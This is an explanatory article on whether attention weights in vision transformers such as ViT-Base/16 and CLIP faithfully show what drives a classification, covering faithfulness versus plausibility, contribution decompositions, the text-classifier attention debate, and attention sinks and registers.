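# Do attention weights show what a vision transformer uses to classify an image?

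## How a vision transformer classifies an image, and what it would mean for attention to explain it

A vision transformer is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into small squares and processing them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google Research introduced the design in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). They took the transformer, by then the standard network for language, and applied it to images with as few changes as possible. After training on collections of 14 million to 300 million images, the vision transformer matched or beat the best convolutional networks, an older kind of image classifier that scans a picture with small local filters.

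The squares in a vision transformer exchange information through an operation called attention. For each pair of squares, the network computes an attention weight, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much information one takes from the other. Researchers often draw these weights over the image as a heatmap and take the bright regions to be the ones the model used to classify it. This interpretation may be right, partly right or badly wrong, depending on the model and on what "used" means.

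### One image through ViT-Base/16

The model ViT-Base/16, for example, is the "Base" size with patches of 16 × 16 pixels. It splits a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels into a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. The model multiplies these by a learned matrix to get the patch token, a vector that also has 768 numbers. It then adds a learned vector that encodes the patch's place in the grid, because attention alone does not use the order of the patches.

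The model adds a CLS token (short for "classification") to the 196 patch tokens, so 197 tokens enter the first layer. The CLS token is a learned vector that starts out the same for every image and doesn't correspond to any location in it. All of its information about a particular image therefore has to come from the patch tokens.

ViT-Base has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each, 144 heads in all, and about 86 million parameters. A head is one self-contained attention computation with its own learned matrices. Its formula comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer:

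Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The head multiplies each token by three learned matrices to get its query, key and value. Q, K and V are tables of these vectors, with one row per token. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes the query as a question, the key as a measure of a token's relevance to that question, and the value as the information the token passes on in reply. The product QKᵀ, where ᵀ means that K's rows and columns are swapped, matches every query with every key and gives a 197 × 197 table of scores. The head divides these scores by 8, the square root of the key length d (here 768/12 = 64), to keep long vectors from producing extreme scores. The softmax then turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. As Dallain and colleagues point out, the tokens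 therefore compete, because more weight on one patch means less on others.

For the CLS token, the result is a weighted sum of value vectors, a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a₁₉₇v₁₉₇, where the a's are its attention weights. If the weights were all equal, each would be about 0.005. Each weight only scales its value vector, and the heatmap doesn't show what that vector contains.

For each token, the layer joins the outputs of its 12 heads end to end, multiplies the result by another learned matrix, and adds it to the token's previous vector. This addition, called the residual connection, means that the layer modifies the token's vector instead of replacing it. An MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network with 3,072 hidden units, then transforms each token separately and adds its result in the same way. Tokens therefore exchange information only in the attention step.

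After the twelfth layer, the classifier computes one score per class from the CLS vector, or 1,000 scores for ImageNet, the usual benchmark of labelled photographs. It does not use the final vectors of the 196 patches. In the last layer, then, a patch can affect the prediction only through the CLS token's attention to it, which is the best reason to look at those weights in particular. But this is true only of the last layer, and the CLS vector that enters it already contains whatever the first eleven layers added.

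### From weights to a heatmap

Dallain and colleagues use a typical method. They take the CLS token's row from the weight table of one layer, normally the last. They drop the token's weight on itself and arrange the remaining 196 weights in a 14 × 14 grid, which gives one map per head. To combine these maps into one, they keep the largest value across heads at each position. Others average the maps.

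None of these steps is forced, and each one changes the picture.

How well attention weights indicate a patch's relevance to a task depends a good deal on the layer. *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that last-layer maps often give high scores to background, and that combining weights over a selected range of layers gave better estimates of relevance.

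An attention map that drops the CLS token's weight on itself doesn't show how much weight the patches receive in total. Suppose the CLS token puts 0.9 of its weight on itself in one head and 0.1 in another. The patches share the remaining 0.1 in the first head and 0.9 in the second, but the two maps can look identical once the plotting software stretches each one to fill its range of colours.

Merging the heads can hide or exaggerate a single head. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, describe a head in ViT-Base/16 that put 0.346 of its attention on one corner patch of a chest X-ray, where text was stamped. If the other eleven heads in the layer spread their attention evenly, the maximum over heads would show the corner at 0.346, about 68 times an even share. The average would show it at about 0.034, less than 7 times an even share. Both results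 would be accurate, but they would give a reader rather different ideas of what the layer does.

The last step, enlarging the map to the size of the photograph, also adds apparent detail. Smoothing the map's 196 values over 50,176 pixels produces soft contours that seem to follow an object more closely than the data can support.

Some vision transformers have no CLS token, so they have no row of CLS attention weights to draw. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tried averaging the final patch vectors and giving the average to the classifier, which worked about as well as the CLS token once they adjusted the learning rate. No single token collects the evidence in such a model, so anyone who wants a map must choose other weights, such as the average attention each patch receives from all the others. People will also call the result an attention map, but it is a different quantity from the CLS token's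 attention.

People came to trust these maps mostly because they looked right. In the original paper, Dosovitskiy and colleagues showed photographs beside their attention maps and wrote that the model attends to regions that are "semantically relevant for classification". They did not remove any of those regions to see whether the prediction changed. They made the maps with attention rollout, which averages the heads in each layer and multiplies the tables of all layers together, and they used a larger model, ViT-L/16. A reader who takes those figures as support for the usual last-layer map is therefore relying on a different calculation. The maps also had practical advantages. The model already computes the weights, and there is exactly one per patch. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) stresses that the weights are part of the model's own computation,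 unlike explanations computed afterwards from gradients. The pictures from DINO, a vision transformer that learns without labels, were even more persuasive, and the word "attention" surely helped. According to *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), drawing the weights became a standard way to explain what a model does, and it remains a common debugging tool despite years of argument over whether it shows causes.

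### Three questions in one

The question "Does attention explain the prediction?" combines at least three questions, and an attention map is not equally good evidence for all of them.

Attention weights show where a head reads from by definition, so no further experiment is needed. If the CLS token puts 0.346 of its attention weight on a corner patch, then in that head it draws on that patch's token more than on most others.

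To find out which regions affect the output, someone has to intervene by covering a region, or switching off the part of the model that processes it, and running the model again. The result can be very different from what the attention map suggests. In a classifier for chest X-rays, Muhumuza and Kalenzi switched off the head in the same position as the corner-reading head. The predicted label changed in 10 of 200 images, and it changed no more often where their earlier analysis had found the head attending to the corner text (4.9%) than where it had not (5.2%). Other heads may carry the same information, or the classifier may make little use of the text, and the head's attention map looks the same in both cases.

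*Which regions count for this class rather than another?* Suppose a photograph shows a dog and a cat. The model processes it once and produces one set of attention weights and 1,000 class scores, so the raw attention map is the same whether we want to explain the score for "dog" or the score for "cat". The weights are also never negative, so a patch that lowers the score for "dog" can be as bright on the map as one that raises it. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) criticized many explanation methods in computer vision because, in practice, they return the same map for every class, even when the image contains several objects. Rollout also returns one map for all classes, because it combines the same weights.

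Most people who show an attention map want to know what the output depends on. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, written during the dispute over attention in language models, Bastings and Filippova (2020) found that it was often unclear why a paper used attention. Usually the goal, stated or not, was to find the inputs most relevant to a prediction. Bastings and Filippova saw no compelling reason to use attention for that, since other methods are designed for it. Their conclusion concerns text and still has to be tested on images, but their description of how papers use attention fits the vision literature well. For example, Dallain and colleagues introduce the attention map as highlighting what the model "identified as important for the task", which conflates where a head reads with what the output depends on.

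### Faithful and plausible

Suppose a pneumonia classifier is trained on X-rays from two hospitals, and the one that treats far more pneumonia stamps its name in the corner of every image. The classifier can score well by detecting that name. If it relies only on the name, a heatmap that marks the name is *faithful*, meaning that its scores match the effect of each region on the model's output. A heatmap that marks the lung is *plausible*, meaning that it shows the region a person would expect. No heatmap can be both in this case, and the plausible one would reassure a radiologist about a model that will fail at the next hospital.

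The example is close to a real case. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied convolutional networks on 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Ranking the images from these two systems by hospital alone gave a score of 0.861 for predicting pneumonia, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network trained on images from both scored 0.931 on new images from the same two systems, but only 0.815 on images from the third, in Indiana. A separate network correctly identified the hospital system for more than 99.9% of images from the first two systems, and a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image was especially influential.

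In the real case, the evidence was more spread out than in the imagined one. When Zech and colleagues divided each image from the National Institutes of Health into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough for the network to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. A faithful map of that network would cover most of the picture instead of highlighting only the marker, and many people would probably dismiss it as noise.

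The two terms come from work on language. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. "Reasoning" is hard to define in a network, so the narrower definition above refers to effects on the output, which can be tested. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heatmap as a set of claims about which parts of the input matter more than others, so one can erase the parts it ranks highest and see whether the decision changes.

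They insist that human judgement should play no part in testing whether an explanation is faithful. If people could tell by looking, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. *An interpretable vision transformer framework for automated brain tumor classification* (2026) describes rollout maps that fall on the tumour in diseased brains as showing "clinical coherence". This shows that the maps are plausible, but they could look the same whether the classifier relied on the tumour or the mapping method merely favoured conspicuous tissue. An implausible map is also ambiguous. If it highlights an empty corner of the image, the classifier may be wrongly relying on that corner, or the map may misrepresent a good classifier.

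Plausibility may have value of its own. *There is More to Attention* (2025), which filters attention maps in order to make them both faithful and plausible, accepts that explanations that are not strictly faithful may still give users valuable insight. That seems reasonable for pointing a reader to the part of a scan worth a second look. Such an explanation does not help someone who must decide whether to trust the classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg warn about this case with the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of it. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, it may be worse for the defendant than no explanation.

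Jacovi and Goldberg do not think any method will pass a strict test of faithfulness. An explanation simplifies the model, so it is bound to be wrong for some inputs, and a determined critic will find them. Jacovi and Goldberg ask researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. By that standard, neither a single misleading attention map nor a page of good-looking ones proves much.

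## Why a large attention weight can carry little of the prediction

An attention map shows the CLS token's attention weights but not the value vectors they multiply. A patch's contribution is its weight times its value vector, so the contribution can be tiny even when the weight is large.

### What one patch adds to a class score

Take one layer and one patch, patch i. In head h, write aᵢʰ for the CLS token's attention weight on that patch, and xᵢ for the patch token as it enters the attention step. The head multiplies xᵢ by its value matrix, which in ViT-Base/16 turns 768 numbers into 64, and the layer's output matrix turns those 64 back into 768. The attention weight is a single number, so it makes no difference whether the head applies it before or after these multiplications. The two matrices therefore combine into one, Mʰ, and what patch i adds to the CLS token in this layer is a sum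 over the heads:

uᵢ = Σₕ aᵢʰ Mʰxᵢ

To score a class, the classifier multiplies the 768 numbers of the CLS vector by 768 learned numbers, a different list for each class, and adds up the products. Call the list for one class w. Doing the same with uᵢ gives the patch's contribution to the score of that class:

contribution of patch i = Σₕ aᵢʰ (w · Mʰxᵢ)

The term in brackets is the projected value. It is the amount the patch would add to the class score if it received all of the head's attention, and it can be negative.

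*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) applies this formula to CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text and often uses a vision transformer to process the images. The paper notes that the formula covers only direct effects. After the attention step, the layer's MLP and any later layers transform the CLS vector further. The formula leaves out how a patch's contribution can change the results of those later steps.

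It also leaves out normalisation, a step that shifts and rescales the numbers in a vector to a standard spread before the classifier uses them. The scaling factor is known for a given image, so one can multiply each contribution by it. But the factor depends on all the patches, so removing one would change it.

Suppose, to keep things small, that a layer had one head and an image had three patches. The projected values here are invented.

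| Patch | Attention weight | Projected value, "dog" | Contribution to "dog" | Projected value, "cat" | Contribution to "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 | −1.5 | −0.30 |
| C | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.10 | 3.0 | 0.30 |

Patch A gets 3.5 times as much attention as patch B but adds less than a fifth as much to the "dog" score. This contribution is the smallest of the three in absolute size. Patch A also adds the same 0.07 to the "cat" score, so it doesn't help separate the two classes. Patch C gets the least attention, but it lowers the "dog" score and raises the "cat" score.

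Removing patch A would still change the model's output, because the weights in a head have to sum to 1. Blocking A before the softmax raises the weights of B and C to 0.67 and 0.33. The score for "dog" then rises from 0.37 to 1.00, and the score for "cat" falls from 0.07 to 0. Blocking B or C instead would move the "dog" score by only 0.41 or 0.15. Patch A supplies almost nothing itself, but its large weight leaves less for the other two. A patch's contribution therefore measures only what it supplied in this run of the model, and removing the patch can have a much larger effect.

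### What the weights settle by themselves

Attention weights alone cannot determine the contributions. A head computes its weights from queries and keys. Suppose we reverse the sign of every number in its value matrix (and in the value bias, a constant that some implementations add). This doesn't change the queries or keys, so every attention weight in that layer stays the same. But each of the head's value vectors now points the opposite way, so every contribution from that head changes sign. One that raised the score for "dog" now lowers it by the same amount. If we do this to every head in the last layer, the original and modified models produce the same usual heatmap.

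Nobody would train the reversed model. Training adjusts queries, keys and values together, and it may well tend to put large weights on patches with useful values. The proof shows only that this isn't guaranteed, so how closely weights and contributions agree in a trained network has to be measured.

Very small weights are more informative than large ones. A patch with zero weight in a head passes nothing to the CLS token through that head at that layer, whatever its value vector contains. The softmax never produces an exact zero, but a weight of 0.001 on a projected value of 5 adds only 0.005. But the same patch may have a large weight in one of the other eleven heads, and its information may have reached the CLS token in an earlier layer or may arrive through another patch's token.

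### One map for every class

In the contribution formula, only w, the list of numbers that the classifier uses at the end, depends on the class. The model computes its attention weights before that point, so the raw attention map is the same for every class. Contributions differ by class because the projected values differ, as the "dog" and "cat" columns show.

The attention map may still tend to give more weight to the object that the model predicts, because the CLS token's query in the last layer depends on information the token has gathered from the previous eleven layers.

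A contribution map can also mislead, because a patch that raises all 1,000 class scores equally doesn't change any class probability. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores. When Gandelsman and colleagues draw a map for one class, they subtract the average map over all the ImageNet classes, which removes what the classes have in common.

### What a late patch token contains

So far "patch i" has meant both a square of the image and the token that started out as that square. In the first layer the two are nearly the same. But patch tokens also attend to each other, so after one layer each one includes information from other squares, and after eleven layers a token in the corner may hold information about a dog in the middle. A bright square on a last-layer map shows that the CLS token drew on the token in that position, but not which part of the image that token's content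 came from.

Zhou, Jiang and Zhu (2025), in *Improving Visual Discriminability of CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation*, measured how distinct CLIP's patch tokens remain from layer to layer. They used the similarity of two patches' vectors to predict whether both patches belonged to the same kind of object or surface. On four datasets, with 1,000 images from each, the predictions improved through the early layers, then got much worse over roughly the last three layers of ViT-B/16 and the last eight of the larger ViT-L/14. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline partly to attention sinks, a few tokens that draw attention from nearly all the others.

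*TraceCLIP* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct check by comparing CLIP's patch tokens with the names of objects in photographs where a box marks each object. Among the tokens entering the last layer of ViT-B/16, the one that best matched an object's name lay inside that object's box only 15.7% of the time. On average, tokens outside the box matched the name slightly better than those inside it.

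However, these tokens evidently still contained local information, in a form that the value and output matrices could extract. When Liu and colleagues computed the same tokens' last-layer contributions to the CLS token, the best-matching patch fell inside the box 65.7% of the time.

### The dispute over text classifiers

Researchers first debated most of this in 2019, in language processing. Bastings and Filippova note that the debate mostly concerned text classifiers far simpler than a transformer. A recurrent network, usually a BiLSTM, read the text word by word in both directions and produced a vector for each word. A single attention step then averaged these vectors, and the classifier used the average.

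Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. To test the agreement, they ranked the words of each text by each measure and compared the rankings. On IMDb film reviews, the rank correlation (1 means the same order, 0 no relation) between attention weights and gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word, averaged 0.37. The correlation with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when a word is deleted, was about 0.3. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, the correlations were between 0.05 and 0.14, depending on the measure and the class.

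They then replaced the attention weights in each trained model and left the rest of the model unchanged. Shuffling the weights at random often changed the output very little. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01, and found some for many texts. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitute weights highlighted "was", but the prediction was practically the same. Changing the weights did change the output in some cases, such as hospital notes that the model classified as showing diabetes, where a few words probably determine the classification.

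In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test. They checked only whether the weights rank the vectors entering the attention step by their importance to the decision, whatever those vectors contain by then. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and ran the classifier again. Removing the vector with the largest weight nearly always had more effect than removing a random one, and where it didn't, the two weights were usually close. But the effect was often near zero even when the weights differed by 0.4. In networks that mostly attended over ten sentences or fewer, removing the sentence with the largest weight changed the decision in only about 9% to 14% of documents.

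Serrano and Smith also removed items in order of attention weight until the decision changed. This took fewer removals than a random order. But in 10 of 16 models, removing items in order of gradient took fewer removals than using attention for more than half of the test documents. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and is not fail-safe.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but objected to the substitute weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace instead picked new weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention may be one explanation of a prediction without being the only one.

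"Attention is not not Explanation" reports that fixing all attention weights at the same value during training barely lowered performance on some datasets. On AG News, the F1 score, an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect, was 0.960 with equal weights and 0.964 with learned ones. When a model depends little on attention, it is not surprising that its weights can be changed with little effect on its predictions.

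They next used the learned weights in a simpler network that looks at each word in isolation. On IMDb this network scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.905 with the BiLSTM's weights, which evidently contained information about which words matter. Finally, they trained whole models that copied the original predictions while attending differently, though the attention differed less than Jain and Wallace had found for the same change in output. Weights from these models mostly worked poorly in the simpler network, which scored only 0.700 on IMDb with them.

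Wiegreffe and Pinter reasonably conclude that whether attention explains a model's output depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. But the adversarial models they trained confirm that a model can reach nearly the same predictions with quite different attention, which weakens the case for treating a heatmap as the sole reason for an output.

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, a language transformer whose base version has 12 layers of 12 heads, like ViT-Base. They multiplied each attention weight by the length of the vector it scales, measured after the value and output matrices have transformed that vector. Earlier work had found that BERT gives very large weights to a marker that separates passages. On 992 passages from Wikipedia, the marker contributed little despite these weights, because its transformed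 vectors were short. The larger its weight, the shorter its vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69).

For ordinary words, Kobayashi and colleagues found almost no such relation (−0.06). The length of a transformed vector was typically between 0.78 and 1.22 times the average, so differences in length would seldom reverse a large gap in weight. Length also can't show whether a vector counts for or against a class such as "dog", because it is never negative and doesn't depend on the class. The projection on w in the contribution formula does show this.

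### What carries over to images

The same algebra applies to a vision transformer because it uses the same attention operation as BERT. Jain and Wallace suspected that their correlations were low because their recurrent network mixes information between words before the attention step. When they replaced it with a network that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradients on IMDb rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. In ViT-Base/16, eleven layers mix information between tokens before the last layer, so there is at least as much reason to expect a gap between each token and its image square.

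Different weights can even give exactly the same output. *Order in the Court* (2021) mentions work by Brunner and colleagues on this problem in language transformers. In ViT-Base/16, each head takes a weighted average of 197 value vectors of 64 numbers each. Keeping the average the same puts 64 conditions on the 197 weights, and keeping their sum at 1 adds one more. That leaves at least 132 independent ways to alter the weights without changing the head's output. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies here too, since the model may be unable to produce those other weights from its queries and keys.

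The correlations measured in text classifiers do not carry over to vision transformers. A text classifier with one attention step sends everything through it, whereas ViT-Base/16 has 144 heads and a residual connection around each attention step, so changing one head's weights would probably matter less. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that substitute weights are especially easy to find for a two-class model because its output is a single number. Matching 1,000 ImageNet scores should be harder. Serrano and Smith explain that so few decisions changed because the evidence is spread over several sentences. The same seems likely to hold for images, where neighbouring patches often show the same object.

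In *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures in words. They blocked the model's access to regions of the picture and measured how much the probability of its text fell. In one of these models, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, attention averaged over all layers and heads predicted these effects poorly, scoring 0.40 against 0.31 for random scores. This is attention from text to image, which differs from a classifier's CLS attention.

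Kang and colleagues then learned one fixed coefficient for each head from 2,000 examples and used these coefficients to combine the same attention weights. The score rose to 0.72, about the same as that of a much slower method that traces relevance back through the model. The attention weights had contained a good deal of information about effects on the output, but averaging the heads equally had hidden it. To learn the coefficients, they had to block regions and measure the effects, so the attention weights alone would not have been enough.

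### Reading contributions instead of weights

The contribution formula suits CLIP well because CLIP has no fixed list of classes. A second network turns a phrase such as "An image of a dog" into a vector, and the model picks the class whose phrase vector is most similar to the image's vector. Using the phrase vector as w, we can compute a patch's contribution to the score for any phrase.

Gandelsman and colleagues first checked how much of CLIP's accuracy comes from the direct effects of attention. They replaced what every MLP adds directly to the final image vector with its average over the ImageNet validation images. Accuracy fell only from 70.2% to 67.0% in ViT-B/16 and from 75.3% to 74.1% in ViT-L/14. Averaging the direct contributions of all the attention layers except the last four also made little difference. This supports using the formula on CLIP's last four layers. The MLPs and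 early layers may still be important, because the replacement did not change how they influence what the later layers receive.

They then added up each patch's contributions over layers and heads, drew the result as a map, and compared it with outlines of the objects in 4,276 ImageNet photographs. The overlap score (mean intersection over union, where 100 is a perfect match) was 54.5 for the contribution maps and 43.8 for raw attention. This is a fair-sized improvement, but only in how plausible the maps look, because the outlines mark where the object is and not what the model used to classify it.

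Liu and colleagues built on this decomposition to label the parts of an image without further training. They found that value vectors alone identified objects much less often than contributions, which include the attention weights. In the last layer of ViT-B/16, value vectors identified the object in a marked box 8.4% of the time and contributions did so 43.1% of the time, so the value vectors cannot replace the weights. The comparison did not include raw attention. Liu and colleagues also did not remove patches to see how CLIP's output changed, so their results show where object information is available but not whether CLIP uses it.

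Gandelsman and colleagues did test how one intervention affects the model's output. They used each head's contributions to find phrases describing what it responds to, and found that some heads respond mainly to location. They then tested CLIP on Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures that place some water birds on land and some land birds on water, so a model that relies on the background makes mistakes. Replacing the location heads' direct contributions with their averages raised ViT-L/14's accuracy on the worst-affected group of pictures from 47.7% to 72.9%. Doing the same to ten random heads raised it to 57.7% at most in five attempts. In the largest model, ViT-H/14, replacing the location heads' contributions raised accuracy less, from 37.2% to 43.3%.

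## Patches that draw attention without describing their own part of the image

In many vision transformers, a few patches of plain background, such as sky or wall, receive a large share of the CLS token's attention. These patches are called attention sinks, and they receive this attention regardless of what their part of the image shows. Zhou and colleagues partly attributed the decline of CLIP's late patch tokens to them. Sinks are the clearest known case of bright spots on an attention map that don't mark evidence for the prediction.

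Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found these patches in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* after LOST, a method that finds objects in photographs without labels, worked well with DINO but poorly with DINOv2, DINO's otherwise stronger successor. DINOv2's attention maps had isolated bright spots in the background, and DINO's did not.

The patch tokens at these spots also had a norm (vector length) roughly ten times that of other tokens. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens had a norm below 100 after the last layer, while 2.37% had a norm above 150. These high-norm tokens began to stand out around layer 15 of 40, and only after about a third of training.

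Darcet and colleagues compared each patch with its four neighbours before the first layer to see where high-norm tokens arise. The patches that later became these tokens were very similar to their neighbours, so they added little information. They also tended to lie near the border, where photographs usually show background.

Darcet and colleagues then tested what the tokens contain with linear probes, simple linear models trained on a token's vector while the vision transformer stays fixed. A probe identified the position of an ordinary patch token 41.7% of the time, but that of a high-norm token only 22.8% of the time. Another probe, trained to reconstruct the patch's pixels, also did worse on high-norm tokens. But when a probe classified the type of aircraft in a photograph from a single token, it was right 17.1% of the time with a randomly chosen ordinary token, 79.1% with a randomly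 chosen high-norm token, and 87.3% with the CLS token.

On ImageNet the same comparison gave a much smaller gap, 69.0% against 65.8%. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found a larger gap in a smaller DINOv2 model, ViT-L/14, where a central patch gave 73.3%, a high-norm patch 84.5% and the CLS token 85.6%. In that model, the vector for a patch of empty background thus identified the image's class almost as well as the CLS token did.

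Darcet and colleagues concluded that large, well-trained models reuse the tokens of redundant patches to store and process information about the whole image.

### Which models have sinks

The table combines observations by Darcet and colleagues with results from two other studies. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the original experiments on more models. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, looked for individual values of extreme magnitude inside the token vectors, which is a slightly different measure.

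| Model | What it learns from | Sizes with extreme patch tokens | Sizes without |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | images without labels | none found | Small, Base |
| DINOv2 | images without labels | Large, Huge, giant | Small, Base |
| OpenCLIP | images with captions | Base and larger | none found |
| DeiT-III | labelled images | Small and larger | none found |
| MAE | images with parts hidden | none found | Large |

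Model size alone can't explain which models have high-norm tokens. Darcet and colleagues thought size was important because only the three largest DINOv2 models had these tokens, but Baxevanakis and colleagues found at least as many in OpenCLIP's Base model as in its much larger Huge model. How a model is trained evidently matters too, but neither group could say which part of the training is responsible.

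The loss of local detail also varies between models. In OpenCLIP's Base model, Baxevanakis and colleagues found that high-norm tokens were much worse than ordinary tokens for reconstructing pixels, but a probe identified their exact position slightly more often (8.19% against 6.76%). The pattern is different again in Swin and PVT, which process the image at several resolutions and have no CLS token. In the PVT model they tested, a probe identified the position of high-norm tokens every time, and these tokens were worse than ordinary ones for classification. The account by Darcet and colleagues therefore applies to plain vision transformers and shouldn't be assumed for other designs.

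### Giving the attention somewhere else to go

Darcet and colleagues reasoned that if a model uses background patches to store information, it could use other tokens instead. They added registers, extra learned tokens that enter the first layer with the CLS token and the patches. A register does not correspond to any part of the image, and the model discards its final vector.

After training with four registers, DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III no longer had high-norm patch tokens. One register was enough to remove the visible spots from DINOv2's attention maps. Linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed. It rose from 84.3% to 84.8% for DINOv2, fell from 78.2% to 78.1% for OpenCLIP, and stayed at 84.7% for DeiT-III.

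Adding registers does not remove the sink. Sun and colleagues found that in the last layer of the largest DINOv2 model with registers, one of the four registers received most of the CLS token's attention. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes registers as moving the sink rather than eliminating it. A heatmap has no square for a register, so the clean map from such a model leaves out most of the CLS token's attention.

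### Ten neurons that place the peak

Retraining a large model just to add registers takes a lot of compute. Jiang and colleagues looked for the mechanism that creates high-norm tokens, hoping to redirect it in an already trained model. They worked mainly with OpenCLIP ViT-B/16.

They first recorded the largest patch norm after every attention step and every MLP, on 1,000 ImageNet images. The norm jumped after the MLP of layer 6, and right after that the CLS token's attention began to concentrate on single patches. This order suggests that the MLP creates the sink and the CLS token then attends to it.

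For each neuron (hidden unit) in that MLP, they then compared its average activation at the most extreme patch with its activation at a random ordinary patch. Fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active at the extreme patch. These neurons were also active at the image's other high-norm patches and almost nowhere else.

To intervene before the sinks form, Jiang and colleagues searched up to layer 5 for the neurons that were most active, on average, at the positions where sinks later appeared. They called the top ten "register neurons". ViT-B/16 has 36,864 MLP neurons.

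While the model processed an image, Jiang and colleagues took each register neuron's highest activation across all tokens, copied it to a chosen patch, and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The chosen patch then acquired the high norm and the CLS token's attention, and the other patches lost both. They could also arrange the bright spots of an attention map in the shape of a heart. The same edit on ten random neurons did not move the high norm or the attention, even when they gave those neurons the register neurons' high activations.

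Finally, they added a token made of zeros and moved the activations to it. The high norm and the attention shifted to this "test-time register", and the spots disappeared from the map. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, where the model matches images to class names without further training, was 71.3% both before and after the edit. For the larger ViT-L/14, it stayed at 76.4%.

Silencing the register neurons without providing a substitute was far more damaging, reducing ViT-B/16's accuracy from 71.3% to 55.6%. This is a loss of 15.7 percentage points, or 22% of the original accuracy. Jiang and colleagues describe it as a drop of about 20%, which is a relative figure.

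### Why an empty patch can be necessary

Moving the attention sink outside the image doesn't reduce accuracy, but removing it cuts accuracy by more than a fifth. This is probably because the model needs a token to absorb attention but doesn't need that token to carry any information about the image.

Two experiments support this. Sun and colleagues took the DINOv2 models with registers and replaced every register's vector, after every layer, with its average over 10,000 images, so the registers could no longer hold any information about the image being classified. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points across the four model sizes and stayed at 87.0% in the largest. Jiang and colleagues silenced the register neurons in OpenCLIP and gave each head one constant key and one constant value to attend to instead, averaged over 1,000 images. Adding the constant key and value brought accuracy back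 from 55.6% to 71.3%.

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, offer a reason why a constant would be useful. Because the softmax makes a head's weights sum to 1, a head with nothing useful to add can't give every token zero weight. It can get nearly the same result by putting most of its weight on a token with a small value vector. In ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer, they found a head in the last layer that put most of its weight on a few background patches, whose value vectors were smaller than those of other patches. Kobayashi and colleagues had found much the same for BERT's separator marker.

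If a sink takes 0.9 of a head's attention and its value vector is close to zero, the head's output comes almost entirely from the other tokens, which share the remaining 0.1. Removing the sink would let those tokens share all the attention, making the output about ten times as large in a network that learned to work with the smaller amount. That would explain the damage from silencing the neurons, but this explanation is an inference from how the softmax works, and the experiments did not isolate the effect.

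A sink's value vector need not be zero. If it is the same for every image, the sink adds a fixed vector, scaled by its attention weight, and that vector doesn't help distinguish a dog from a cat. The weight may still differ between images, though, which changes how much all the other patches contribute.

According to Sun and colleagues, fewer than four numbers in such a token's vector are enormous, and these are nearly constant across images. Jiang and colleagues think these few numbers dominate what a register does in the attention step because the rest are so much smaller. A probe can still read the small numbers, which may be why probes find so much information about the image in these tokens. If this is right, the tokens contain information about the whole image, but the classifier doesn't need it.

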